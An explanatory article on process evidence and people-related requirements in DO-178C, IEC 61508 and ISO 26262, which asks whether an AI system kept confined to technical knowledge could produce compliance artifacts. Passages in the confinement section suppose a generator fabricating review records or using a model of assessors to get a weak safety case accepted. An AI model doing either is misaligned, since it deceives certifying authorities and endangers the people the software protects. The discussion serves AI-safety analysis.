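# Safety-critical software standards and the knowledge of people and organizations that compliance requires

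## Process evidence, and why it raises a question about AI systems

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, such as the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces, shut down a chemical plant or apply a car's brakes. Three standards shape much of how companies develop it: DO-178C for aircraft, IEC 61508 for industry in general, and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. Under all three, a company has to show both that the software works and how the company made it: who wrote each part, who checked it, which version they checked, and which requirement that part serves.

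This second kind of material is process evidence, which shows how people developed and checked the software. It includes plans, review records and audit reports. Product evidence concerns the software itself and consists of test results, analyses and mathematical proofs. Even if a car's brakes work in every test, it still matters who reviewed the code, because showing that the software is safe by testing alone would require too many tests.

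### Why testing is not enough

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the first day and stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs triggers them. An engineer who doubts a steel beam can make it thicker, but there is no equivalent way to strengthen software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress.

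Designers also have to meet extremely low failure rates. For civil transport aircraft, the figure most often quoted is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even with a single system built to that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many systems. The figure formally excludes software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable wherever engineers quantify the rest of the risk.

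Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a test at this level would last. They took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the mean time to failure μ is

μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If n copies with a mean time to failure of μ are tested until the r-th failure, the test is expected to last μ × r / n. With μ at 10¹⁰ hours, testing one copy until it fails would take about 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would reduce this to 114 years. Even that is optimistic, because a single failure supports only a very rough estimate and such equipment is usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

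Even a long test without failures gives only limited assurance that software will keep running without failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about the software and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). This probability is one half when t equals t₀, so the observer must see a billion hours without failure before giving the software an even chance of running for a billion more.

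The obvious shortcuts do not help much either. Testers can fix each fault as they find it and extrapolate the improvement in reliability, but the faults that remain are the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli fitted an improvement curve to one experimental program and estimated that the last fault the testers needed to remove would take about 340,000 years to appear. Separate teams can write several versions of a program, with the output decided by vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Testing faster than real time could in theory work for a system that takes one input a day, but a flight control computer takes ten or more a second.

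According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

So assessors also look at how the company made the software, but this process evidence does not close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini ran a similar calculation for development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh will not succeed. They judged that a good method by itself supported "only modest claims", and that adding a long failure-free test supported only somewhat stronger ones.

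The standards require less than a proven number. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, quotes the standard's stated purpose, which is software that does its job with a sufficient "level of confidence in safety". Process evidence can add to that confidence even when nobody can say by how much. A careful reviewer may catch a fault that no practical test would trigger, and an assessor who cannot count the remaining faults can still check that the review took place.

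### The three standards

Each standard grades software by criticality level, which sets how strict the requirements are.

RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same content as ED-12C a month later. The series dates from 1982. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, recognizes DO-178C as an acceptable way, but not the only one, to show compliance with the airworthiness rules. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the matching document from the European aviation regulator, lets a company propose an alternative if it ensures equivalent software safety and the agency approves it. Software is assigned a level according to the worst effect its misbehavior could have on the aircraft, from Level A, which has the most rigorous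 objectives, to Level E, which has none. An applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the data that demonstrate it.

IEC 61508 applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions in any industry. iTeh Standards, which distributes the text, gives the example of an interlock that stops a machine's rotating blade when its cover is open. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition in 1998 and the current one in April 2010. The IEC (2010) classes it as a basic safety publication, which means it supports standards for particular sectors and can be used where none exists. No EU directive has harmonised it, so following it brings no automatic presumption of legal conformity, but the consultancy Gofore's guide *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) describes it as widely used for complex, highly critical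 software and electronics. Its safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. A third edition is close, with voting on its first part due to end on 13 November 2026. The changes listed by the IEC include more detailed requirements on people's competence and new requirements on levels of independence.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. The first edition (2011) covered passenger cars, and the second, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), added trucks, buses and motorcycles. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, the strictest. This standard is not law either. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical manufacturers' association, says companies follow it anyway because most contracts with electronics suppliers demand it and because German product liability law puts the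 burden on car makers to prove that they developed the product by state-of-the-art methods. Strictly speaking, only a judge could decide afterwards whether ISO 26262 was necessary, but ZVEI advises companies to assume that it is.

According to the scope of ISO 26262, some of the standard's requirements concern the technology of the product, and others concern the development process and are meant to "demonstrate the capability of an organization with respect to functional safety". ISO kept this sentence in the draft of Part 8, on supporting processes, that went to ballot on 14 October 2026.

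### One braking requirement, from text to sign-off

42HOW's *Safety Concept Design of "ESC+eBooster" Function Safety in Two-box Scheme* (2022) describes a system that combines an electronic brake booster with electronic stability control. One safety goal, rated ASIL D, is to avoid too little deceleration when the driver brakes. In a dissertation on purely electromechanical brakes, Schrade also arrived at ASIL D for the guarantee of low decelerations.

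The goal becomes the system's top safety requirement, and engineers break it down until they have requirements a programmer can implement. The rest of this example is invented, but its steps are ordinary. Suppose one software requirement, SR-12, is that if the signal from pedal sensor 1 is outside its valid range, the software shall switch to sensor 2 within 20 milliseconds.

Engineer A designs and writes a function that does this, and labels both the design and the code SR-12. Test T-40, also labeled SR-12, feeds in an out-of-range signal and measures how long the switch takes. Engineers call these recorded links from each requirement to its design, code and tests, and back, traceability. The links let an engineer find requirements that nobody tested and code that no requirement calls for.

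Engineer B, who did not write the function, reviews it and notices that it accepts a signal just beyond the limit. B files a problem report. Engineer A corrects the code, changing version 1.3 to 1.4, and adds the boundary case to test T-40, which passes. B approves the new version, and the approved items enter a baseline, the fixed set on which further work builds. Configuration management, the control of versions, changes and problem reports, allows someone to reconstruct this history years later. Without it, nobody could tell whether B had approved version 1.4 or the faulty 1.3.

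The separation between A and B is a small example of independence, the requirement that different people produce an item and check it. ZVEI describes two further layers of checking above the reviewers. An auditor, perhaps from the quality department, checks whether the company carries out the processes in its safety plan. An assessor, which may be a person or a body, judges whether the project complies. The assessor examines the safety case, which is the company's argument, with evidence, that the system is safe, and typically relies on the results of the reviews and audits. The higher the ASIL, the more independent of the development team the assessor must be. Spoken assurances are not enough at any stage. If satisfied, the assessor signs off by recommending that the product be accepted.

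An artifact is any document or data item that the standard requires along this path. The roughly equivalent term is "work product" in ISO 26262 and "life cycle data" in DO-178C.

In the file on SR-12, the switching time that T-40 measured is product evidence. B's review record, the problem report and the auditor's report are process evidence. A document often contains both kinds. A test report, for example, also records who ran the test and on which version. If someone deleted every name from the file, the function would still switch sensors in time and T-40 would still pass, but the assessor could no longer tell whether A had reviewed A's own code.

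### The question for a confined AI system

Some proposals for safer AI would confine a system to a technical domain and keep knowledge of people out of it, on the reasoning that a system unable to predict people would struggle to deceive or manipulate them. Braking software seems well suited to this approach because it deals with pedal travel, hydraulic pressure and timing, which involve no psychology. But a certified project needs more than code and test results, and much of the rest concerns people. If a generator (an AI system that produces compliance artifacts) has to write the review records and the safety plan as well as the code, the confinement may fail in the kind of engineering where it seemed easiest to maintain.

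Whether it fails depends on what "knowledge of people" means. The phrase can cover at least three kinds of knowledge, which differ a good deal in what they would let a system do.

The least of them is template text, words about roles that a generator copies from earlier documents. The safety plan for the brakes will contain a sentence requiring someone other than the author to review each unit. The generator can reproduce that sentence without knowing who works on the project, and the sentence would fit almost any company. Template text may be good enough for parts of a plan, but it cannot supply B's review record. That record has to state that a particular person examined version 1.4 on a particular day, and a generator that filled it in from a template alone would be inventing the review.

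An organizational record supplies the missing facts by storing who did what, in which role and unit, and who reports to whom. Payroll systems hold similar facts. A database query can then do part of the independence check by testing whether the reviewer and the author are different people and whether they report to the same manager. The query doesn't use any information about what either person thinks.

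A behavioural model of people is a representation used to predict what people believe, want or will do. It could help answer questions that the organizational record leaves open, such as whether B read the code or only signed the form, whether B would have reported the boundary fault if A had been B's boss, and how weak a justification this assessor would accept. Such predictions could help a company find careless reviews, but could also help a generator get a weak safety case accepted.

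Compliance may require the behavioural model. ZVEI notes that an assessor recommends acceptance only when convinced, so it tells companies to write a clear and convincing chain of argument. People who write to convince usually have a reader in mind. However, ZVEI also says that the assessor's main criteria are the published objectives of the standard's clauses, and a generator might meet those objectives without predicting anything about the assessor.

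The answer may therefore differ for template text, the organizational record and the behavioural model. A standard could require a detailed organizational record but no behavioural model. A confined generator might then work from a staff table in which A and B are only labels. In practice, however, a language model trained on ordinary human writing would bring a good deal of knowledge about how people behave to the braking project, even if no artifact in the file required it.

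## What DO-178C requires a project to write about people

DO-178C lists 22 data items, ranging from plans and requirements to test results and the compiled program. The company applying for certification, called the applicant, produces the items required for its software level. Most of them concern only the software. When an item does cover people, the applicant usually has to describe a role's responsibilities or what someone did, but seldom has to identify the person.

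DO-178C sets no requirements on the applicant company's internal organization, as Pothon (2012) notes in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, a guide to the changes in the latest edition. Developers and reviewers may work in one team or in separate departments, as long as the applicant can show that the right people checked the work and that someone could get faults corrected.

Real project documents are hard to find because manufacturers treat their designs as proprietary. One exception comes from NASA's Langley Research Center, where two teams each wrote software to guide a planetary lander to the surface, following DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard. The software ran only in simulation, but the project still produced 18 documents totaling more than 1,000 pages (Hayhurst, 2008, *Guidance and Control Software Project Data Volume 4*). The documents contain many flaws because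 novices wrote them, and the FAA uses them in training courses where students look for those flaws.

### Where people enter the data items

The table covers the nine items in which people matter most, judging by the contents DO-178C sets out for each. "Conduct" means what people did or, in a plan, what they are supposed to do.

| Data item | Name | Role | Reporting line | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
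| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | No | Yes, for each organization involved | Only between applicant and suppliers | Planned |
| Software Development Plan | No | Hardly | No | Planned |
| Software Verification Plan | No | Yes | No | Planned, including how reviewers stay independent |
| Software Configuration Management Plan | No | Yes | Only between applicant and suppliers | Planned, including how the project controls changes |
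| Software Quality Assurance Plan | No | Yes, with its authority | Not as such, but authority has to come from somewhere | Planned |
| Software Verification Results | Yes, or a staff number, where independence applies | No | No | Yes: what someone checked, and the result |
| Problem Reports | No | No | No | Yes: the problem and the correction |
| Software Quality Assurance Records | Yes, or a role separate from development | Yes | No | Yes: reviews, audits and deviations |
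| Software Accomplishment Summary | No | Yes, for suppliers | Only between applicant and suppliers | Yes, in summary |

The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification is the applicant's agreement with the authority on how it will comply. The applicant lists the organizations taking part, what each is responsible for and, since DO-178C, how it will oversee its suppliers. This comes close to a chart of which companies answer to which. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, a supplier may run its own quality assurance, but the applicant has to authorize the supplier's processes and keep evidence that its own quality staff evaluated the supplier's.

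The first page of the NASA example, Hayhurst's *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification for the Guidance and Control Software Project* (2013), gives the author's name and workplace. The plan could have met the same requirement without naming its author.

The development plan deals mainly with methods, programming languages and tools. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a paper from LDRA, which sells testing tools, says applicants should also use the plan to show that development and verification are separate responsibilities. The verification plan must also explain how the project will keep them separate wherever the software level requires it.

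Both NASA teams worked from the same plans, standards and requirements, and each produced its own design, code and verification data. The teams could share the plans because these described roles, but each needed its own review records because a record reports a particular event. Hayhurst's *Guidance and Control Software Project Data Volume 3* (2008) contains the Pluto team's review records and test logs, which would have been false under the other team's name.

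A project needs to identify individuals mainly in its verification results. DO-178C does not require names, but where a check has to be independent, LDRA advises applicants to provide evidence that the person who carried it out had no part in developing the item. A name is enough, as is a staff number that always refers to the same person. Under the FAA's guide, applicants may package their data in any convenient way, so they can record the identification in a database log instead of on a signed form.

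If a check turns up a discrepancy, the project should record it in a problem report. The report identifies the affected item, describes the problem in enough detail for someone to judge its effect on safety, and gives the corrective action. The project does not have to say who made the mistake or why. In some cases, it must show that two groups communicated. When a software change could affect the wider system's requirements, the software team has to inform the system engineers and assess any reply. The FAA tells its engineers to look for data showing that this happens.

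Quality assurance records describe conduct most directly, and they can be very thin. To show that quality staff reviewed the plans, an applicant may supply a matrix that matches each plan to the objectives of DO-178C, or just a statement that the review took place. A generator could produce that statement in a second, whether or not anyone had reviewed the plans. The FAA therefore tells its engineers who receive only a statement to check a sample of the plans themselves and compare their findings with the recorded conclusion. This check would catch a review that missed obvious faults, but if the plans were good, it would not reveal whether anyone had reviewed them.

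The accomplishment summary, which comes at the end, is essentially a completed version of the certification plan that also records any departures from the plan and whether suppliers complied. For every problem report still open, the applicant has to describe the possible effect on safety and justify leaving the problem unfixed. This justification resembles persuasion more than any other required text does, since the applicant wants the authority to accept software with a known fault. Its required content, though, is about the fault: what it limits, what harm it could do and what anyone has done to reduce that harm.

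### Independence as identity and as authority

The glossary of DO-178C defines independence as a separation of responsibilities that ensures objective evaluation. For verification, this means that someone other than an item's developer verifies it, and the project may use a tool to achieve the equivalent of the human check. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure corrective action.

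The verification rule requires only that someone other than an item's developer verify it, so two programmers on the same team can review each other's code. DO-248C, a companion document that explains DO-178C without adding requirements, confirms that verifiers don't have to be in a separate reporting structure or company, according to LDRA.

The independence rule applies differently to high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from directly. Where independence applies, the person who coded a low-level requirement may not write the test cases for it. In the braking example, engineer A wrote the function for SR-12 and later added the missing boundary case to test T-40. If SR-12 were a low-level requirement in Level A or B aircraft software, someone else would have had to write that case. DO-248C lets the programmer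 write the tests for high-level requirements, on the grounds that several people usually work out such requirements together.

Parameter data items, configuration tables that a project can load separately from the program, require more people. One person creates the file, another verifies it, and a further independent reviewer checks that the verification was done properly. The same reasoning applies to tools used in development. In *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), a EUROCAE/RTCA user group explains that for the most critical tools, the tool's developers should not write the cases that verify it.

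According to DO-248C, these requirements are meant to prevent a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. This assumes that someone who misreads a requirement while coding will probably misread it the same way while testing. The committee that wrote the standard turned this assumption about how people think into a rule about who does each job. A project can follow the rule by checking that two names differ, without knowing how either person reads requirements.

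DO-178C requires quality assurance staff to have authority as well as separation from development, so comparing names is not enough to check their independence. Suppose that engineer C, from the quality department, finds that B approved version 1.4 without using the checklist that the verification plan prescribes. C is neither A nor B, so C is independent in the sense that applies to verification. But C lacks the required authority if C can only write a memo, which B's manager can ignore when the schedule is tight. A quality engineer who could withhold approval until B repeats the review would have that authority, even if that engineer were no further removed from the code than C.

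To record authority, a company needs to store which role may block which release and who, if anyone, may overrule the block. The applicant sets out this authority in the quality assurance plan, and the records can show it in use, for example in an audit finding that led to a repeated review. All of this fits in an organizational record. Predicting whether C would really stand up to a senior manager would need a behavioural model of people, but DO-178C does not require the applicant to make that prediction.

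DO-178C also defines quality assurance largely through this supervisory role. Before release, the project holds a final conformity review, which checks, among other things, whether it can rebuild the software from its archive. Pothon points out that quality staff only have to obtain assurance that this review takes place, though many people assume they must carry it out.

### How many objectives require independence

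Annex A of DO-178C lists objectives in ten tables, which show the levels at which each objective applies and whether the project must achieve it with independence. Published counts of the objectives that require independence differ. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, while other published tables give 30, 18, 5 and 2. The marks in Annex A support the lower figures.

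| Level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives | Verification objectives with independence | Quality assurance objectives with independence | Total with independence | Rapita Systems' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 13 | 5 | 18 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The totals differ by three at every level. Only one of the ten tables has exactly three objectives at all four levels, the table on certification liaison (the applicant's dealings with the authority). The higher totals probably include those three by mistake, since Annex A does not mark them for independence and LDRA omits that table from its list of those with independence requirements.

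At Levels C and D, no verification objective requires independence, so a programmer may check their own code. Every quality assurance objective requires independence at every level where the objective applies, so somebody must still have the authority to get things corrected, even on less critical software. The less critical levels also keep a good deal of process work. Planning, configuration management, quality assurance and certification liaison account for 13 of the 26 objectives at Level D, compared with 21 of the 71 at Level A.

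At Level B, 13 verification objectives require independence. Holloway and Graydon identify them in their reconstruction of the argument behind the standard.

| Item under verification | What the project must show with independence at Level B |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | They comply with the system requirements. They are accurate and consistent. Their algorithms are accurate. |
| Low-level requirements and design | They comply with the high-level requirements. They are accurate and consistent. Their algorithms are accurate. |
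| Source code | It complies with the low-level requirements. |
| Parameter data item file | It is correct and complete. Its verification is achieved. |
| Compiled program | It complies with the low-level requirements. |
| Tests | They execute every statement. They take every decision in the code to each of its outcomes. They exercise the data and control links between components. |

Level A, which applies to the most critical software, differs from Level B mostly in who does the work. It adds only two objectives. One is a stricter measure of test coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The other is a check on any code that the compiler adds without a direct counterpart in the source. But the number of verification objectives with independence rises by 12. Ten of those are checks that a Level B project already carries out,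 such as whether the test procedures are correct, and at Level A someone else has to do them.

For a generator, this means that higher levels require more organizational records, but of much the same kind. A Level A project has to track authors and checkers for more items than a Level B project does, but it needs no new type of fact about them.

### Control of the records and inspection by the authorities

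DO-178C assigns each data item to one of two control categories, which determine how strictly the project manages changes to it. Category 1 requires the full set of controls, including baselines, problem reports and a review of each change. Category 2 omits many of these, but the project must still identify the item, keep it and protect it against unauthorized changes, so it must know which roles are authorized to make changes.

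The category can depend on the software level. DO-178B put the design description for Level C software in category 2, although programmers wrote the source code from it and the code was in category 1. Pothon reports that the committee regarded this as an error and moved the design description to category 1. Verification results, problem reports and quality assurance records are in category 2 at every level. Lighter control makes sense for these because they describe past events. If B reviews a new version of the code, B writes a new record and leaves the old one unchanged.

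Certification liaison has the same three objectives from Level D to Level A. The applicant has to establish communication and understanding with the authority, obtain its agreement on how to comply, and substantiate that it did comply. Under its 2017 circular, the FAA may choose not to take part in liaison, and the applicant can then consider all three objectives satisfied once it has produced the documents listed for them. Establishing understanding therefore does not always require the applicant to know what the authority's staff think.

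The applicant routinely sends the authority only the certification plan, the accomplishment summary and an index that identifies the exact version of every data item. It must make everything else available on request. Most records about individual people therefore stay inside the company unless an auditor asks for them.

Auditors ask questions, usually at four points that the authorities call stages of involvement. These stages come from the authorities' own procedures, not from DO-178C.

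1. The planning review takes place before most of the development. The auditors examine the plans, including how the project intends to achieve independence and oversee its suppliers.
2. During the development review, they follow samples of requirements through to design and code, and look at the records of the reviews.
3. The verification review covers test cases, results and coverage. Here an auditor can check whether the person who coded a low-level requirement also wrote its tests.
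4. At the final review, they examine the accomplishment summary, the problems still open and the conformity review.

Auditors watch some work being done as well as reading the records. The FAA notes that its engineers typically choose to watch the applicant regenerate parameter data files from the archive during the conformity review. If the files did not come out right, the applicant would fail even if a generator had written a flawless record of the exercise. Nobody can repeat a past code review in the same way. An auditor can reread the code and question the reviewer, but has to rely on the record for who did the review and when.

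Applicants can be unsure what a particular authority will accept as independent, and LDRA advises them to settle this early with the FAA's designated engineering representatives, who are authorized to act for the agency. Applicants then learn what their assessor expects by asking, and a confined generator could work from the written answer.

### What an applicant may replace, and the standard's current standing

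DO-178C separates objectives, which state what a project must achieve, from activities, which describe ways of achieving it. Holloway and Graydon quote the clause that lets an applicant "adopt alternative activities to those described in this document" if the authority approves. Pothon agrees that only the objectives are binding, but stresses that the activities are also part of the guidance and have a long record of success.

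An applicant could therefore replace a meeting to read through the code with another kind of analysis, but it could not drop independence, because Annex A attaches independence to the objective. For verification, the definition of independence allows a tool to replace the human checker, which raises the separate question of how far to trust the tool. The definition allows no such substitute for the authority of quality assurance. An applicant can automate much of the auditing, but someone in the company must still be able to insist on a correction.

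Applicants who want to depart further from the standard can propose an alternative method. DO-178C now mentions an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as one way to justify it. The FAA expected its engineers to need help from technical specialists to evaluate such arguments. An applicant who takes this route has to convince a reader with its own argument instead of working from a list of fixed objectives.

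DO-178C is the current edition, and according to the FAA, its 2017 circular recognizing the standard is active. An applicant who chooses to use the circular must follow it in all applicable respects.

A company with established DO-178B processes may still use them for new software if it has already used them on a certified product of at least the same level, it has not changed them significantly, and they have no known deficiencies. The FAA may ask for evidence that the company resolved every process-related problem report and audit finding, so an audit record from one aircraft can affect how the company may develop software for another years later.

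## What IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 require about people and organizations

Unlike DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 set requirements for a company's internal organization. Both require a company to identify who is responsible for each safety activity, ensure that those people are competent, and choose an assessor with sufficient organizational independence from the developers. ISO 26262 also requires a safety culture, which seems to be the requirement a staff database is least able to meet.

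### Responsibility and competence under IEC 61508

Clause 6 of IEC 61508 Part 1 deals with managing functional safety, the part of overall safety that depends on electronic and programmable systems working correctly. A late draft of the first edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), lists 16 matters for the responsible organization to consider, several of which concern people. The organization should identify the persons, departments and other organizations that carry out and review each phase of the work, settle who has the authority to approve modifications, and plan periodic audits, including how independent the auditors need to be. It must also inform everyone of their responsibilities.

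An organization can record all of this. Even for the duty to inform people, it can keep a dated message, although the message would not show that anyone had understood it.

The draft was less strict about competence. It required organizations to consider procedures for ensuring that people were competent, but the details were in an informative annex, so they were only guidance. IEC kept the annex informative when it published the first edition in 1998. The second edition, in 2010, made competence a requirement for everyone. Curtis (2011), in *Briefing*, explained to process engineers that companies now had to identify every person who carried out a defined activity, and that all had to be competent for their duties. Previously, only assessors had faced a binding requirement.

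Competence in this sense depends on the job. For example, according to the *Competence Guidelines* of the 61508 Association, a British industry group, someone who installs a pressure transmitter has to be able to install it properly but does not have to be an expert in functional safety. The company also has to keep people's competence up to date and reassess it, so an old certificate may not be enough.

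Under the 1997 annex, a company should judge a person's competence by their knowledge of the application, the technology, safety engineering and the law, and by their experience and qualifications. It should judge more rigorously when a failure would do more harm, the SIL is higher, or the design is newer. The more competence a job demands, the more closely the person's past work should match it. Most of the inputs are facts that a company can store, such as courses, exam results and past projects, but somebody has to decide whether, for example, five years on engine control is close enough to braking.

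Clause 5, on documentation, affects how much of this information a generator would need. In the 2010 edition, IEC treats documentation as information, so a database entry can serve in place of a signed form. According to a note, each party needs to hold only the information its own activity requires. A generator that writes test procedures could therefore work without the training records.

The same clause also requires documentation to be easy to understand for the people who have to use it, so the writer must know something about them. Usually, knowing their role is enough. Maintenance technicians need different instructions from software testers, and a company can test a manual on a few technicians instead of relying on a generator to predict how they will read it.

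### Who may assess a system under IEC 61508

Clause 8 of Part 1 covers the functional safety assessment, in which an assessor examines the evidence and judges whether the system achieves functional safety. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), written mainly for the process industry, suggests a procedure. The assessor prepares a plan and checklists, and a contact person on the project gathers the evidence for each item. The assessor then reviews the evidence clause by clause, discusses open points with the team and writes a report recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

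Under the guide, a company's evidence should include competence records and a description of its system for assessing competence. The guide's sample questions include whether the project manager has identified the project members, whether they are competent for their work, and whether the checkers are independent enough. A list of names would answer only the first question.

IEC 61508 defines three levels of independence for the assessor:

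- An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organization is separate from the responsible organizations in its management and other resources.

When a company builds the system, including its software, the required level depends on the SIL. In the other phases, such as hazard analysis, installation and operation, it depends on the harm a failure could cause, which the standard grades from A to D. IEC 61508 has a separate table for each case. The table below combines them because their entries follow the same pattern, but consequence A does not always lead to SIL 1.

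| | Consequence A, or SIL 1 | Consequence B, or SIL 2 | Consequence C, or SIL 3 | Consequence D, or SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical consequence | Minor injury | Serious permanent injury, or one death | Several deaths | Very many deaths |
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum for familiar designs | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Minimum for unfamiliar designs | Minimum for familiar designs | Insufficient |
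| Independent organization | No recommendation | No recommendation | Minimum for unfamiliar designs | Minimum |

"Familiar" and "unfamiliar" are shorthand for several factors. The 1997 draft favors the stricter choice if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is complex, is new, uses new technology, or has few standardized features. If no sector standard settles the matter, the company should explain its choice. A generator could draft that explanation from facts about the design and the company's past projects.

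In the draft, the minimum levels were only highly recommended, and a company could go below them if it wrote down its reasons. The wording later became firmer. Yokogawa, which carries out such assessments, reproduces the 2010 table in *Functional Safety Assessments* with the labels "minimum required" and "insufficient", and concludes that only an independent organization can assess a SIL 4 system.

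According to the IEC guidance reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional*, an in-house body may qualify as an independent organization if its management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. A small firm may have to hire an outsider even when only an independent person is required. Because company names are a poor guide to independence, the record has to show who manages the assessors and who pays for their work.

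Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), based on a consultant's experience of teaching a course, reports that what these rules mean by independence is widely misunderstood. Many companies discover late in a project that their assessors already work inside the development team, when the reporting lines may be hard to change. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in emphasizing the problem. But an up-to-date organizational record would reveal such a gap early, without anyone having to predict how the assessors would behave.

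Assessors need to understand people. The 61508 Association advises them to become less critical and more helpful when someone reacts defensively. A generator would need this skill only if it went beyond preparing the evidence and took over the meetings.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 Part 1 has closed, but the edition is not yet out. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date, and the 2010 edition remains current until then.

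IEC (2025) circulated a draft with a separate clause on functional safety audits and a new annex on independence. The annex is normative, meaning it contains requirements, and has separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. Verification checks the output of each phase, while validation checks the completed system or software against its safety requirements. A company that now records the independence of its assessors would therefore also have to record the independence of the people who do verification and validation.

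IEC (2026) lists more detailed competence requirements among the changes in the final text, but the list of changes in the 2025 draft did not include them. In Part 3, on software, IEC has added a table of management activities that continue throughout the software's life, and has moved the traceability requirements from the individual phases into this table.

### Roles and supplier agreements under ISO 26262

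Part 2 of ISO 26262 separates management of the whole organization from management of a particular project. At the organizational level, the standard requires a competence management system to ensure that people's competence is "commensurate with their responsibilities". The company must also produce evidence that it manages competence.

The project manager has to ensure that a safety manager is appointed to plan and coordinate the safety activities and track their progress. The safety plan assigns responsibility for each activity and sets out its timing, the resources it needs and the work products it should deliver. For the brakes, a generator could fill in much of this plan from a project schedule and a staff table. It would need data on which engineer is responsible for testing the pedal sensors, but not on whether that engineer gets on with the safety manager.

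Car makers buy many of their electronic systems from suppliers, so Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement between customer and supplier. In it, the companies name their safety managers, divide the safety activities between them and list the information and work products they will exchange. Before choosing a supplier, the customer must also evaluate whether it can develop the product to the standard. The customer bases much of that evaluation on the supplier's past projects and evidence of quality management, but still has to judge whether they are good enough.

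The agreement extends the organizational record to cover both companies. If the brake supplier finds a fault in SR-12, the requirement to switch sensors within 20 milliseconds, the agreement should specify whom to tell at the car maker and who must assess the effect on the vehicle. A generator could follow those entries without predicting whether the supplier would be tempted to keep quiet about the fault.

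### Confirmation measures and independence grades

ISO 26262 requires three types of check on whether a project complies, which it calls confirmation measures. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains how they differ:

- A confirmation review examines a key work product, such as the safety plan or safety case, against the requirements of the standard. The reviewer considers whether it is correct, complete, consistent and adequate.
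- A functional safety audit covers the project's processes. The auditor also checks that the required work products exist and that the company has justified any activities it changed or left out.
- A functional safety assessment is the broadest check. The assessor considers the work products, the processes, and whether the safety measures are suitable and effective.

A company can combine the three on a simple project. It should plan the assessment no later than the start of system-level development, carry it out progressively, and finish it before releasing the product for production.

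For each measure, the standard specifies one of four independence grades:

- **I0:** The company should carry out the measure. If it does, the person who carries it out must be different from those responsible for creating the work product.
- **I1:** The company must carry out the measure, using a different person from those responsible for creating the work product.
- **I2:** The company must carry out the measure, using someone independent of the team responsible for the work product. This person must not report to the same direct superior.
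- **I3:** The company must carry out the measure, using someone independent of the department responsible for the work product in management, resources and release authority.

Release authority is the power to approve something for release. In the 2018 edition, the grades generally rise with the ASIL.

| Confirmation measure | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis and risk assessment | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
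| Review of the safety analyses | I1 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Review of the integration and test strategy | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Functional safety audit | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | None | I0 | I2 | I3 |

The hazard analysis is an exception because engineers use it to set the ASIL. If they rated a dangerous braking failure too low, the project would apply weaker requirements to all later work, including how independent the checks must be.

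Suppose engineer A writes the safety analysis for the ASIL D brakes, and the analysis needs an I3 review. B, who has the same manager as A, meets only I1. D works in the same department under a different manager and meets I2. E works in the quality department, but the head of development controls E's budget and decides on release for both departments, so E also meets only I2. F works in a department with its own management, budget and release authority, so F meets I3 and can review the analysis.

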